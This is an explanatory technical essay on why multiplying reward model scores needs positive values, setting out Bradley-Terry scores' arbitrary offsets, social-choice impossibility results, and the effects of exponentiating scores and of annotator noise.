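# Making reward model scores positive so that they can be multiplied

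## Why does multiplying rewards need positive numbers, and why do reward models not supply them?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use these models to train chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a well-known early case, InstructGPT, in which OpenAI trained a reward model on its labellers' choices between outputs, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to maximise the score. Many developers want responses to have several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and train a reward model for each. They usually combine the scores into one ranking with a weighted sum, but they can also multiply them, a method that comes from the economics of bargaining.

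Reward models can produce negative scores, and multiplying them can give the worse response a higher product. Suppose response A scores −3 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while response B scores 2 and 5. B is better on both counts, but A's product is 12 and B's is 10.

Two negatives are not the only trouble. A response with scores (−1, 5) has the product −5. Improve its second score from 5 to 10 and the product drops to −10, so the better response ranks lower. In general, a small rise in one reward changes the product at a rate equal to the product of all the other rewards, and the rise only helps if that number is positive. With three or more rewards the outcome depends on whether the count of negative scores is odd or even, which has nothing to do with quality. If every reward is positive, all of this disappears: raising any one of them raises the product. (Zero is a borderline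 case. The pairs (0, 1) and (0, 100) tie.)

Theoretical work on multiplying rewards tends to assume that they are nonnegative. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. *Projection Optimization* (2025), which is about training language models on several objectives, assumes that rewards lie between 0 and a fixed bound. It notes that when rewards are positive, its family of aggregation rules gives Pareto-optimal results, meaning that no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

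Adding 5 to every score above makes B win by 70 to 2, as it should. But the choice of 5 can decide other, closer comparisons, and a reward model's training doesn't determine the right number to add.

### Where the scores come from

The most common kind of reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from its original form, in which each item has a positive strength $p$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability

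$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ be any real number, which is what a neural network's last layer naturally produces. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the function that turns any real number into a number between 0 and 1. The raw output $r$ is a logit score.

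Training needs only comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks one, $y_c$, over the other, $y_r$. The reward model, usually a language model with a small linear layer on the end, gives each response a score. The loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% probability that the chosen response is preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 3 points higher, the predicted probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If it scores 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

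Now add to every score some quantity $C(x)$ that may depend on the prompt but not on the response:

$$\big[r(x,y_c) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

$C(x)$ cancels, so the predicted preferences and the loss stay the same on any set of comparisons, however large. Scores of 2 and 5 predict that the second response wins 95% of the time, and so do scores of −3 and 0, or 1,002 and 1,005. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a term like $C(x)$, and describe the ambiguity as well known. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) says the ambiguity "should not surprise the reader".

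$C$ is a function of the prompt, not a single number. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the loss doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to those for another. A reward model could give a score of zero to a mediocre answer to a cooking question and to an excellent answer to a legal one. A second reward model could do the reverse, and no comparison data could show that either was wrong.

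Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, encountered this problem when they combined several reward models trained for the same task. They point out that if the models have different values of $C(x)$, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work similarly normalised scores to average zero for each prompt. Both methods set zero by convention, in the middle of whatever responses the data contained. Neither makes the scores suitable for multiplying, because if the scores for a prompt average zero and are not all identical, at least one of them is negative.

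So a score of −3 doesn't mean that a response is bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score has no probabilistic meaning. The textbook just mentioned says at one point that reward models output the probability that an input is "of high quality", but its own derivation shows that only the difference between two scores converts into a probability.

The scale's unit is better defined than its origin, because a one-point gap always means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance, that the higher-scoring response is preferred. But the gap measures how reliably labellers agree, not how much the difference matters. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a response with tidier formatting, the gap is large even though the difference matters little. The scores therefore don't determine how many points of helpfulness are worth one point of harmlessness.

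Not all reward models have an arbitrary zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on labels for single responses (toxic or not, factual or not) are not underdetermined in this way. The sigmoid of such a model's score estimates the probability that the label applies, so a score of zero means even odds. The scores can still be negative, however.

### What a product does with an arbitrary zero

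For a single reward model the arbitrary origin does no harm. Someone who samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the same winner whatever $C(x)$ is. Fine-tuning is safe too. The standard objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference policy (the language model as it stood before this training). Its best solution is

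$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Adding $C(x)$ multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every response to $x$, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Shifting the scores in a weighted sum doesn't change the probabilities either, because the shifts add up to one constant per prompt.

Products behave differently. Take $n$ utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$, all positive. The Nash product of a response is $\prod_i u_i(y)$, and its $n$-th root is the geometric mean. Let $c_i$ be positive constants and $a$ any constant. Then

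$$\prod_i c_i u_i(y) = \Big(\prod_i c_i\Big)\prod_i u_i(y),$$
$$\big(u_1(y) + a\big)\,u_2(y) = u_1(y)\,u_2(y) + a\,u_2(y).$$

In the top line, the extra factor is the same for every response, so the best response stays the best. This property is called scale invariance. In the bottom line, the extra term $a\,u_2(y)$ varies from response to response, so the order can change. For example, a response with utilities (4, 4) has a product of 16, and one with utilities (1, 9) has a product of 9. Multiplying each response's first utility by 10 changes the products to 160 and 90, so the first response still wins. Adding 10 to each first utility instead changes the products to 56 and 99, so the second response wins. The arbitrary shift in the first reward model's scores gives extra weight to the second reward.

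A product of rewards depends on where zero is, but pairwise comparisons don't determine that. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader point that any non-linear transformation of the scores is sensitive to the unknown offset $C(x)$. Reward models have no equivalent of the disagreement point in bargaining theory, which is what each party gets if the parties reach no agreement. Each party measures its gains from that point, so the problem doesn't arise there in the same form.

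### Why anyone wants a product

One reason to multiply scores anyway, rather than add them, is that a sum needs weights. Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the baseline in their experiments and tried nine weights. An even split worked best when they picked the best of several samples, but a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best when they fine-tuned the model, even though the two reward models were the same in both cases. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) write in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that with a product, the relative scales of the rewards "do not need to be tuned".

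The other reason is that a sum lets a high score make up for a very low one. Fan and colleagues give the example of two users, where utilities of (10, 0) have a larger sum than (4, 4) but a smaller product, 0 rather than 16. Wang and colleagues give a subtler example using reward model scores. One response beats a reference response 90% of the time on each of two properties. Another beats it 99% of the time on the first property but only 45% of the time on the second. Measured from the reference, the first response scores about 2.2 on each property, and the second scores 4.6 and −0.2. Both raw sums are about 4.4, so a rise from 90% to 99% on one property fully offsets a fall from 90% to 45% on the other, which few people would accept if the second property were harmlessness.

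When rewards are multiplied, a fixed drop in one reward shrinks the product by a larger fraction the lower that reward already is. If one reward halves, another must double to make up for it, whatever their starting values. But halving only makes sense on a scale with a meaningful zero. Celsius lacks one, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. One of Mandal and Gan's axioms for fair objectives makes this dependence explicit by requiring that comparisons depend only on ratios of values.

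There is some evidence that a product-type reward can work in practice. *GTAlign* (2025) trained language models on a Cobb-Douglas combination of user welfare and model welfare (a product in which each factor can have an exponent) and compared it with a linear combination and with each welfare measure alone. The product-type reward scored highest on the paper's measure of social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. This result supports multiplying quantities that already have a usable zero, but it doesn't establish where to put the zero of a Bradley-Terry score.

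### Three quantities that go by the name "product of rewards"

A policy, here, is a language model considered as a source of random responses. Once responses vary, a product of rewards could be any of the following:

- The per-response product, $\prod_i u_i(x,y)$. It ranks individual responses. A developer who uses it as the training reward maximises its average over the policy's responses.
- The product of averages, $\prod_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u_i(x,y)]$. It ranks whole policies. Mandal and Gan's Nash welfare has this form.
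- The average log-sum, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\sum_i \log u_i(x,y)\big]$. Wang and colleagues' training objective has this form, with a probability in the place of each $u_i$.

For ranking single responses the log-sum and the per-response product are interchangeable, since the logarithm preserves order. For ranking policies they are not, and it is easy to construct three policies of which each one wins under a different definition:

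| Policy | Utilities of its responses | Average of per-response product | Product of averages | Average log-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always (4, 4) | 16 | 16 | **2.77** |
| Erratic | (1, 1) or (6, 6), equally often | **18.5** | 12.25 | 1.79 |
| Lopsided | (9, 1) or (1, 9), equally often | 9 | **25** | 2.20 |

The lopsided policy never gives a balanced response, but its averages are (5, 5). Fan and colleagues object to the product of averages for this reason. In their example, a policy yields (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, so it looks fair on average, although every episode has a Nash welfare of zero. They instead calculate the welfare of each episode and maximise the average.

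In reinforcement learning with several objectives, averaging before applying the non-linear function gives "scalarised expected returns", while applying the function before averaging gives "expected scalarised returns". *AETDICE* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that averaging and a non-linear function do not commute. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order makes no difference for a weighted sum. This is probably why people used to weighted sums tend not to specify the order.

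*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends averaging rewards before combining them when a user's utility comes from many runs of the policy, and after combining them when it comes from a single run. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that processes videos in bulk and cares about average cost and speed, and a patient who will undergo a treatment once. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question seems more like the patient.

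Taking the $n$-th root of the product can't change the order of two responses, but it can change the order of two policies once scores are averaged. The average geometric mean is 4 for the steady policy, 3.5 for the erratic one and 3 for the lopsided one, so the steady policy beats the erratic policy, which had won on the plain product. Fan and colleagues take the root.

The three quantities also differ in how strictly they require positive utilities. For the average log-sum, every utility of every possible response must be above zero, because the logarithm is otherwise undefined. The per-response product allows zeros but not negative utilities. The product of averages allows some negative utilities, provided that each average is positive.

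Scale invariance holds for all three only when the objective contains nothing else, and fine-tuning normally adds a KL penalty. Multiplying one utility by 10 makes either kind of product ten times larger but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the trained model moves further from the reference policy. In the log-sum, the same factor only adds a constant, $\log 10$, which drops out just as $C(x)$ did for a single reward. Someone who fine-tunes on the per-response product therefore still has to tune the scale of the utilities, which they do implicitly when they choose $\beta$.

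## Can any conversion avoid an arbitrary choice?

Converting scores and then multiplying them is a rule for ranking responses from their raw scores. There are infinitely many such rules, so nobody can check them one at a time. Economists instead list what a ranking may depend on, then prove which rules meet those restrictions.

The method comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. In a central paper, *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), d'Aspremont and Gevers consider a planner who has a table of utilities, with a row for each option and a column for each person. The theorems are about tables of numbers, so the rows can also be candidate responses to a given prompt and the columns reward models. In a later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002), d'Aspremont and Gevers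 note that the numbers need not be utilities and that the framework can serve as a kind of multi-objective decision theory. Park, Liu and colleagues applied social choice theory to reward models in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). They estimate a separate model for each user and combine the models with rules that satisfy six of the theory's axioms.

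### Sums ignore shifts and products ignore units

Four conditions are enough to single out the sum. For responses and reward models, they are:

- Independence: the order of two responses depends only on the scores of those two. The scores of a third response make no difference.
- Strong Pareto: if response A scores at least as high as B on every reward model, and higher on at least one, A ranks above B. Responses with identical scores tie.
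- Anonymity: swapping the columns, so that every helpfulness score becomes a harmlessness score and vice versa, doesn't change the ranking.
- Shift invariance: adding a separate constant to each model's scores doesn't change the ranking.

In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers also require the ranking to stay the same when every model's unit changes by the same factor, but their proof doesn't use this. An example with numbers shows how the proof works. The responses (3, 5) and (1, 7) have equal sums. Subtracting 1 from both first scores and 5 from both second scores leaves (2, 0) and (0, 2). These are mirror images, so they tie by anonymity, together with independence and Pareto. Shifts don't affect the ranking, so (3, 5) and (1, 7) tie as well. A response with a larger sum, such as (4, 5), beats (3, 5) by the Pareto condition and therefore beats (1, 7).

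The result for products is the same theorem in logarithms. If every utility is positive, multiplying $u_i$ by a constant $c_i$ adds $\log c_i$ to $\log u_i$. A rule that ignores separate changes of unit therefore ignores separate shifts of the logarithms, and it must rank responses by

$$\sum_i \log u_i = \log \prod_i u_i.$$

For example, (4, 4) and (2, 8) both have a product of 16. Dividing the first utilities by 2 and the second utilities by 4 gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are again mirror images. Moulin's textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism* states that independence of individual zeros characterises the sum and that independence of individual scales characterises the Nash product.

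This answers much of the question for Bradley-Terry scores. Their zeros are arbitrary, so a rule for combining them should be shift invariant. If converting the scores and multiplying them ranks even one pair of responses differently from the sum of the raw scores, that rule either depends on an arbitrary zero or breaks one of the other three conditions.

Anonymity is the easiest of the three to reject, since a developer may care more about harmlessness than about helpfulness. Without it, shift invariance still leads to a weighted sum, provided that the ranking is continuous (if A ranks strictly above B, a small enough change in their scores can't reverse that). Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, prove the counterpart for products. They replace strong Pareto with weak Pareto, which only requires A to rank above B if A is higher on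 every score. On positive utilities, the continuous rankings that satisfy weak Pareto and ignore separate changes of unit are those that maximise

$$\prod_i u_i^{w_i}, \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

with at least one exponent above zero. This is the Cobb-Douglas form that *GTAlign* used.

The choice of exponents can change which option wins. With equal exponents, (4, 4) beats (1, 9), but with exponents of 1 and 3, (1, 9) wins by 729 to 256. Fan and colleagues are right that a product doesn't require anyone to tune the relative scales of the rewards, but someone still has to decide how much each reward matters, and choosing equal exponents is one such decision.

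### Negative scores leave one model in charge

A product of raw scores fails when some of them are negative, as the case of (−3, −4) beating (2, 5) showed. Weymark and Tsui show that no continuous patch can work, even if the zero is meaningful and the patch treats positive and negative scores separately. When scores can take any real value, the only continuous rankings that satisfy weak Pareto and stay the same when the unit of each model's scores is changed separately are strongly dictatorial. This means the ranking depends on only one reward model's scores, and the others don't even break ties.

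*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof. With two reward models, changing the units never moves the point (0, 0) or changes a score's sign, but it can turn (1, −1) into (0.001, −1000) or any other point with the same signs. All responses with a positive first score and a negative second score must therefore compare with (0, 0) in the same way. They can't all tie with it, because weak Pareto ranks some of them above others. So they are either all better than (0, 0) or all worse, and the same goes for responses with a negative first score and a positive second score.

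Suppose that both kinds of mixed response are worse than (0, 0). A contradiction follows in four steps:

1. The point (0, −1) must also be worse than (0, 0), because a mixed response such as (0.5, −0.5) beats it on both scores. For the same reason, every point with one zero and one negative score is worse than (0, 0).
2. By continuity, (0, −1) is also worse than points very close to (0, 0), such as (−δ, 0) for a small enough δ.
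3. Likewise, (−δ, 0) is worse than (0, −ε) for a small enough ε.
4. Now multiply all second scores by ε. This turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) where it was, so step 2 implies that (0, −ε) is worse than (−δ, 0). Step 3 established the opposite.

At least one kind of mixed response must therefore be better than (0, 0). If that kind has a positive helpfulness score, a response that scores 0.001 for helpfulness and −1,000 for harmlessness beats one that scores zero on both. The rest of Nebel's proof shows that, in this case, the helpfulness score also determines all other comparisons.

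One possible way around this theorem is to give up continuity. A rule could rank every response whose scores are all positive above every response with a negative score, and use the product only to order the all-positive ones. The ranking would then jump whenever a score crossed zero. That could be reasonable if zero were a meaningful threshold, for example the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, but the zero of a Bradley-Terry score has no such meaning.

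Scores of exactly zero are also a problem. Weymark and Tsui find that strong Pareto is compatible with their other conditions when utilities are positive, but not when they can be zero. Strong Pareto requires (0, 100) to rank above (0, 0), but both have a product of zero. Breaking the tie in favor of (0, 100) would violate continuity. For any δ > 0, (ε, 100) has a smaller product than (δ, δ) once ε is small enough, so in the limit as ε and then δ go to zero, (0, 100) can't rank above (0, 0).

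### If the unit is arbitrary too

Since a one-point gap in logit scores reflects only how reliably labellers agree, a developer may reasonably refuse to treat it as a measure of importance. For that developer both the zero and the unit of each score are arbitrary, and the ranking should stay the same under any change of the form

$$r_i \mapsto a_i + b_i r_i, \qquad b_i > 0,$$

with separate constants for each model. This requirement turns out to leave very little.

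Take one model's scores for responses A and B, say 2 and 5. Multiplying by 100 and subtracting 200 turns them into 0 and 300. In general, a rescaling can carry any two scores $s < t$ to any other two scores $s' < t'$. The constants are

$$b = \frac{t'-s'}{t-s}, \qquad a = s' - bs.$$

If the model gives A and B equal scores, a shift carries them to any other pair of equal scores.

This works for each reward model separately. So if each model's order of A and B is the same in two tables of scores, a set of rescalings turns A's and B's scores in one table into their scores in the other. The rescalings also change the scores of other responses, but by independence these don't affect how A ranks against B. The rule must therefore rank A and B the same way in both tables, which means its ranking depends only on which of the two each model prefers, whether by 3 points or by 300.

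In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers credit this observation to Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Utilities that are cardinal and non-comparable (the differences within one person's utilities are meaningful, but nothing is comparable between people) become equivalent to ordinal utilities once independence holds. They explain that this is because a non-trivial comparison of gains needs at least three measurements. Two scores give only one gap, so there is no second gap to compare it with.

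Arrow's impossibility theorem now applies. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options and people may order them in any way, a rule that uses only those orders and satisfies independence and Pareto must have a dictator. Here, the dictator is a reward model whose strict preferences always prevail.

The proof for two models is short. Independence and strong Pareto imply that it doesn't matter which response is which, so the rule has to resolve every disagreement between the models in the same way: helpfulness always wins, harmlessness always wins, or the two responses always tie. Suppose they always tie, and consider three responses that the helpfulness model orders B, A, C from best to worst and the harmlessness model orders A, C, B. The models disagree about A and B and about B and C, so both pairs tie. Then A must tie with C, but both models prefer A to C, so the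 tie violates Pareto and the rule must be one of the two dictatorships.

The argument applies however the rule converts the scores, whether it exponentiates them, passes them through a sigmoid or adds a constant before multiplying. It does assume that the rule must handle every possible table of scores. A developer who knew that certain combinations never arise might avoid the conclusion, but this doesn't look promising because helpfulness and harmlessness models often give conflicting scores.

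A more serious objection is that a rule may not have to be invariant just because the unit is arbitrary. Nebel notes that this inference is disputed, and cites his own papers among those that question it. A rule can contain constants that change along with the units. If a developer retrains a reward model and its scores come out ten times larger, dividing its weight in a sum by ten restores the old ranking. Compensating for a shift is harder, because the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. The developer would have to run the old reward model on every prompt to recover its zero, which was also arbitrary.

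The impossibility rests on three premises that a developer could realistically drop: that no unit is meaningful, that no zero is meaningful, and that only a pair's own scores affect its order. (Dropping Pareto would also work, but few people would want a rule that can prefer a response that is worse on every count.)

### Accepting the unit

A developer can decide that one point on the helpfulness model is worth a fixed number of points on the harmlessness model. Each model's zero can stay arbitrary. The developer then ranks responses by the sum or a weighted sum of the scores, which rules out any product that would rank them differently.

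The drawback is that the unit affects the outcome. Moulin points out that if an arbitrator maximises the sum of utilities, each person gains by exaggerating the strength of their preferences, whereas exaggeration has no effect under a product. Differences in how often labellers agree can similarly inflate one reward model's scores relative to another's. Suppose labellers agree 95% of the time on a typical helpfulness comparison and 73% of the time on a typical harmlessness comparison. The score gaps are then about 3 points and 1 point, so helpfulness has about three times as much influence on an unweighted sum, even if harmlessness matters more.

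### Taking a zero from outside the scores

The missing third measurement can be the score of a reference response to the same prompt. If a model gives the reference a score of $r_0$, the ratio

$$\frac{r(A) - r_0}{r(B) - r_0}$$

survives every rescaling, because a shift cancels within each difference and a change of unit cancels in the ratio. Take the scores 2 and 5 again, with a reference score of 1. The gains are 1 and 4. After the rescaling above, the three scores become 0, 300 and −100, and the gains become 100 and 400, so B's gain is still four times A's. The product of gains over all the models therefore ranks A and B in the same way whatever the zeros and units are. Nash's bargaining theory uses the disagreement point for this purpose.

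This only works for responses that beat the reference on every model. Otherwise some gains are negative, and Weymark and Tsui's dictatorship result applies again. Someone also has to choose the reference, because comparison data can show how a response scores relative to it but not which response should count as zero.

Moulin illustrates how much rides on that choice with a town that stretches along a line from 0 to 1. The residents want a new facility close to home, so each one's utility is minus the distance to it. These utilities are never positive, so the product is unusable until someone moves the zero. One option is to give everybody zero utility at a distance of 1. Another is to give each resident zero utility when the facility is as far from their home as the town allows. Moulin leaves the best locations uncomputed, but they are easy to find for two residents, one living at 0 and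 the other at 0.5. If the facility is at a point $y$ between them, the products are

$$(1-y)(0.5+y) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-y)\,y.$$

If everyone's zero is set at a distance of 1, the best location under the product is 0.25, halfway between the two homes. If each resident's zero is set at their own greatest distance, the best location is 0.5, at the second resident's home. That resident is never more than 0.5 away, so the second option raises their zero, and each step of distance removes a larger share of their utility. Moulin remarks that under a product, raising one's own zero always benefits oneself. Under the sum, all locations between the two homes are equally good with either option.

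Knowing that the models share a zero is not enough if nobody knows where it is. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that when units are arbitrary, an unknown common zero is no better than separate zeros. To see why, start with the scores $(r_1, r_2)$ and make only changes that respect a common zero:

1. Add 1 to both models' scores: $(r_1 + 1,\; r_2 + 1)$.
2. Double the first model's scores: $(2r_1 + 2,\; r_2 + 1)$.
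3. Subtract 1 from both: $(2r_1 + 1,\; r_2)$.
4. Halve the first model's scores: $(r_1 + 0.5,\; r_2)$.

The first model's scores have moved by half a point and the second model's haven't moved. If none of these steps changes a rule's result, then shifting the models' scores by different amounts can't change it either. So if the units are arbitrary, a developer who moves every model's zero by the same amount to treat them equally has still made an arbitrary choice.

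Reward models that share both a zero and a unit allow comparisons of level, such as "this response is more helpful than it is harmless". A developer could then rank responses by their lowest score and break ties with the next-lowest, a rule called leximin. The 1977 paper derives leximin from independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, plus two mild conditions and a different invariance requirement, that the ranking must stay the same when any increasing transformation is applied to all the scores alike. The sum also meets both mild conditions, so the paper attributes the whole disagreement between the sum and leximin to what information each treats as meaningful. This result fits Eisenstein and colleagues' warning about taking the minimum of several reward models' scores, since their models had no common zero.

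When scores have a meaningful zero and a shared unit, the theory no longer determines a single rule. Moulin shows that several plausible conditions, including a preference for equality, allow a family of rules. The family includes the sums of powers $\sum_i u_i^p$ with $p$ between 0 and 1, and the ordinary sum is the case $p = 1$. As $p$ approaches zero, the ranking approaches that of the product. The family also includes sums of negative powers, whose rankings approach leximin as $p$ decreases further. For the responses (4, 4) and (1, 9), the second ranks higher at $p = 1$, by 10 to 8, the two tie at 4 when $p = 0.5$, and the first ranks higher under the product. Choosing $p$ means choosing how much to favour balanced responses, and better calibration of the scores can't determine that choice.

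### Letting other responses count

The remaining option is to give up independence and let the ranking of A and B depend on the scores of other responses to the prompt. The Borda count, a voting method, does this. With three responses, the one that a reward model scores highest gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0, and the points are added across models. The method uses only the order of each model's scores, so shifting the scores or changing their unit has no effect, and no single model always determines the final ranking.

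When responses get points for their rank, a
change in one response's scores can reverse the order of two others. Suppose the helpfulness model orders three responses A, C, B and the harmlessness model orders them B, A, C. In total, A gets 3 points, B gets 2 and C gets 1. If only C's scores change, the orders could become A, B, C and B, C, A. Then A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C still gets 1. B now beats A, although the helpfulness model still ranks A above B and the harmlessness model still ranks B above A. Measuring gains from the worst response in the batch creates the same kind of dependence.

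Economists disagree about whether this drawback is acceptable. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue that richer information about utilities is the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. Their argument favours using a meaningful unit or zero. Marc Fleurbaey describes the alternative of using people's preferences over the supposedly irrelevant options. For reward models, the choice depends partly on what information is available. Comparison data can't supply a meaningful zero, but other responses to the same prompt are easy to sample.

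Partly relaxing independence doesn't help. A developer who samples ten responses might require only that the ranking of any nine never depends on the scores of the tenth. Drawing on work by Julian Blau, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that this seemingly weaker requirement is equivalent to independence for pairs. For any two responses, the scores of the other eight can be changed one response at a time. Each change leaves the order of the remaining nine intact, and the pair is always among them, so its order never changes.

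A single response must therefore sometimes change how the rule orders the others. According to the 2002 survey, the exact list of options always matters without some form of independence. For a chatbot, that list is whatever the developer sampled, so the rule could rank the same two responses in the opposite order in a second batch.

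## What happens when the scores are exponentiated?

A developer who wants arbitrary zeros to make no difference, and who isn't willing to give up independence or continuity, ends up with a weighted sum of the raw scores. Exponentiating each score before multiplying leads to the same place. Every real number has a positive exponential, so the developer can pick a positive constant $t_i$ for each reward model (a "temperature") and use $e^{r_i/t_i}$ as its utility. The product is then

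$$\prod_i e^{r_i(y)/t_i} = \exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{r_i(y)}{t_i}\Big).$$

The right-hand side increases with the sum in its exponent, so the response with the highest product also has the highest weighted sum of raw scores, with weights $1/t_i$. With both temperatures at 1, raw scores of (−3, −4) give a product of about 0.0009 and raw scores of (2, 5) give about 1,097, so the better response ranks higher.

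Shifts and changes of unit now have different effects:

$$e^{r+a} = e^a\, e^r, \qquad e^{br} = (e^r)^b.$$

When the scores are exponentiated, adding a constant to one reward model's scores multiplies every response's utility by the same factor, which doesn't change the order of the responses. Changing the unit of the scores raises each utility to a power, and that exponent acts as the reward model's weight in the product. This is the reverse of what normally happens with a product of positive utilities, where the order depends on where each utility's zero is set but not on its unit.

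Exponentiating also puts zero utility at a score of minus infinity, which no response ever has. A one-point drop removes 63% of a response's utility whether the score falls from 5 to 4 or from −20 to −21, so low scores get no special protection. Both reasons for wanting a product therefore disappear, since the weights matter again and a high score can again make up for a very low one. Wang and colleagues' two responses, whose raw sums tied, also tie here. An exponentiated score, measured from the reference, is the odds of beating the reference, so the products are 9 × 9 and 99 × 9/11, both 81.

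### The case for exponentiating

The best argument for exponentiating the scores is that it recovers the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model. Logit scores are the logarithms of those strengths, so exponentiating them undoes the logarithm. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023).

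Strengths have a meaningful zero, because an item of strength zero would never beat an item of positive strength. Their ratios are also meaningful, because an item of strength 6 has twice the odds of beating any given rival as an item of strength 3. Multiplying all strengths by the same constant doesn't change any predicted probability, so strengths form a ratio scale, like lengths or masses. The arbitrary offset $C(x)$ only multiplies all the strengths for a prompt by $e^{C(x)}$, which doesn't affect how products of strengths compare across responses to that prompt.

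Multiplying strengths also multiplies the odds that one response is preferred to another. If labellers favour A over B by 3 to 1 on helpfulness, and B over A by 2 to 1 on harmlessness, the combined odds are 3 to 2 in favour of A. *Consistent Aggregation of Simply Scalable Families of Choice Probabilities* (Aczél, Gilányi and colleagues) characterises choice models in which every option has two or more ratio-scale values. These include a version of Luce's choice model with an exponent on each scale. Luce's model extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options.

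Those exponents are the weak point, because their effect depends on how strength is defined. The strengths are unique only because the win probability has the form $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Squared strengths $q_i = p_i^2$, with the formula $\sqrt{q_i}/(\sqrt{q_i}+\sqrt{q_j})$, fit any set of comparisons exactly as well. But squaring the helpfulness strengths and leaving the harmlessness strengths alone would double the weight on helpfulness. The choice of formula is a convention, and the usual one ties the scores' unit to how noisy the annotators' choices are.

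### Annotator noise as a weight

Suppose that annotators have an underlying utility $u$ and choose response $i$ over response $j$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\kappa(u_i - u_j)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ measures their consistency. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses this formula to simulate annotators: at $\kappa = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\kappa$ grows they approach perfection. The standard loss assumes that $\kappa$ is 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can estimate it without a calibration reward, meaning some responses whose utilities are already known. The trained score is therefore $r = \kappa u$ plus an offset, and the strength is proportional to $(e^u)^\kappa$. Annotators' consistency ends up as an exponent.

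The annotators' consistency, $\kappa$, can change which response wins when groups of annotators disagree, but not when they all prefer the same response. Say the first group has $\kappa = 3$ and prefers A by 1 unit of utility, while the second has $\kappa = 1$ and prefers B by 2 units. The sum of utilities favours B. The score gaps are 3 points for A and 2 points for B, so the product of strengths favours A. If annotators are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow, so the unit depends on when the developer stops training or on whatever regularisation limits the scores.

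Noise is also hard to tell apart from disagreement within a group. If half of a group strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, the pooled labels look like those of a group with no preference. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) fits separate scores for each judge, so it can distinguish less discerning judges from those with different preferences. This requires knowing who made each comparison.

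A respectable argument for giving consistent annotators more weight goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) follow Edgeworth in comparing different people's utilities using the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect, as a common unit. In an earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), they prove that a very weak monotonicity condition on society's preferences leads to a weighted sum of utilities, with each person's weight the inverse of their just noticeable difference. Logit scores already have roughly this unit. If "noticeable" means that people pick the better option 75% of the time, one noticeable step is about 1.1 points on every reward model's scale, so adding scores amounts to counting noticeable steps.

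The argument is much less convincing when the reward models represent qualities instead of people, because labellers can easily notice differences that matter little, such as tidier formatting.

A developer can also choose such weights openly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes rating annotators on consistency, such as whether they give the same answers over time and under different framings, and multiplying each annotator's share of the training loss by that rating.

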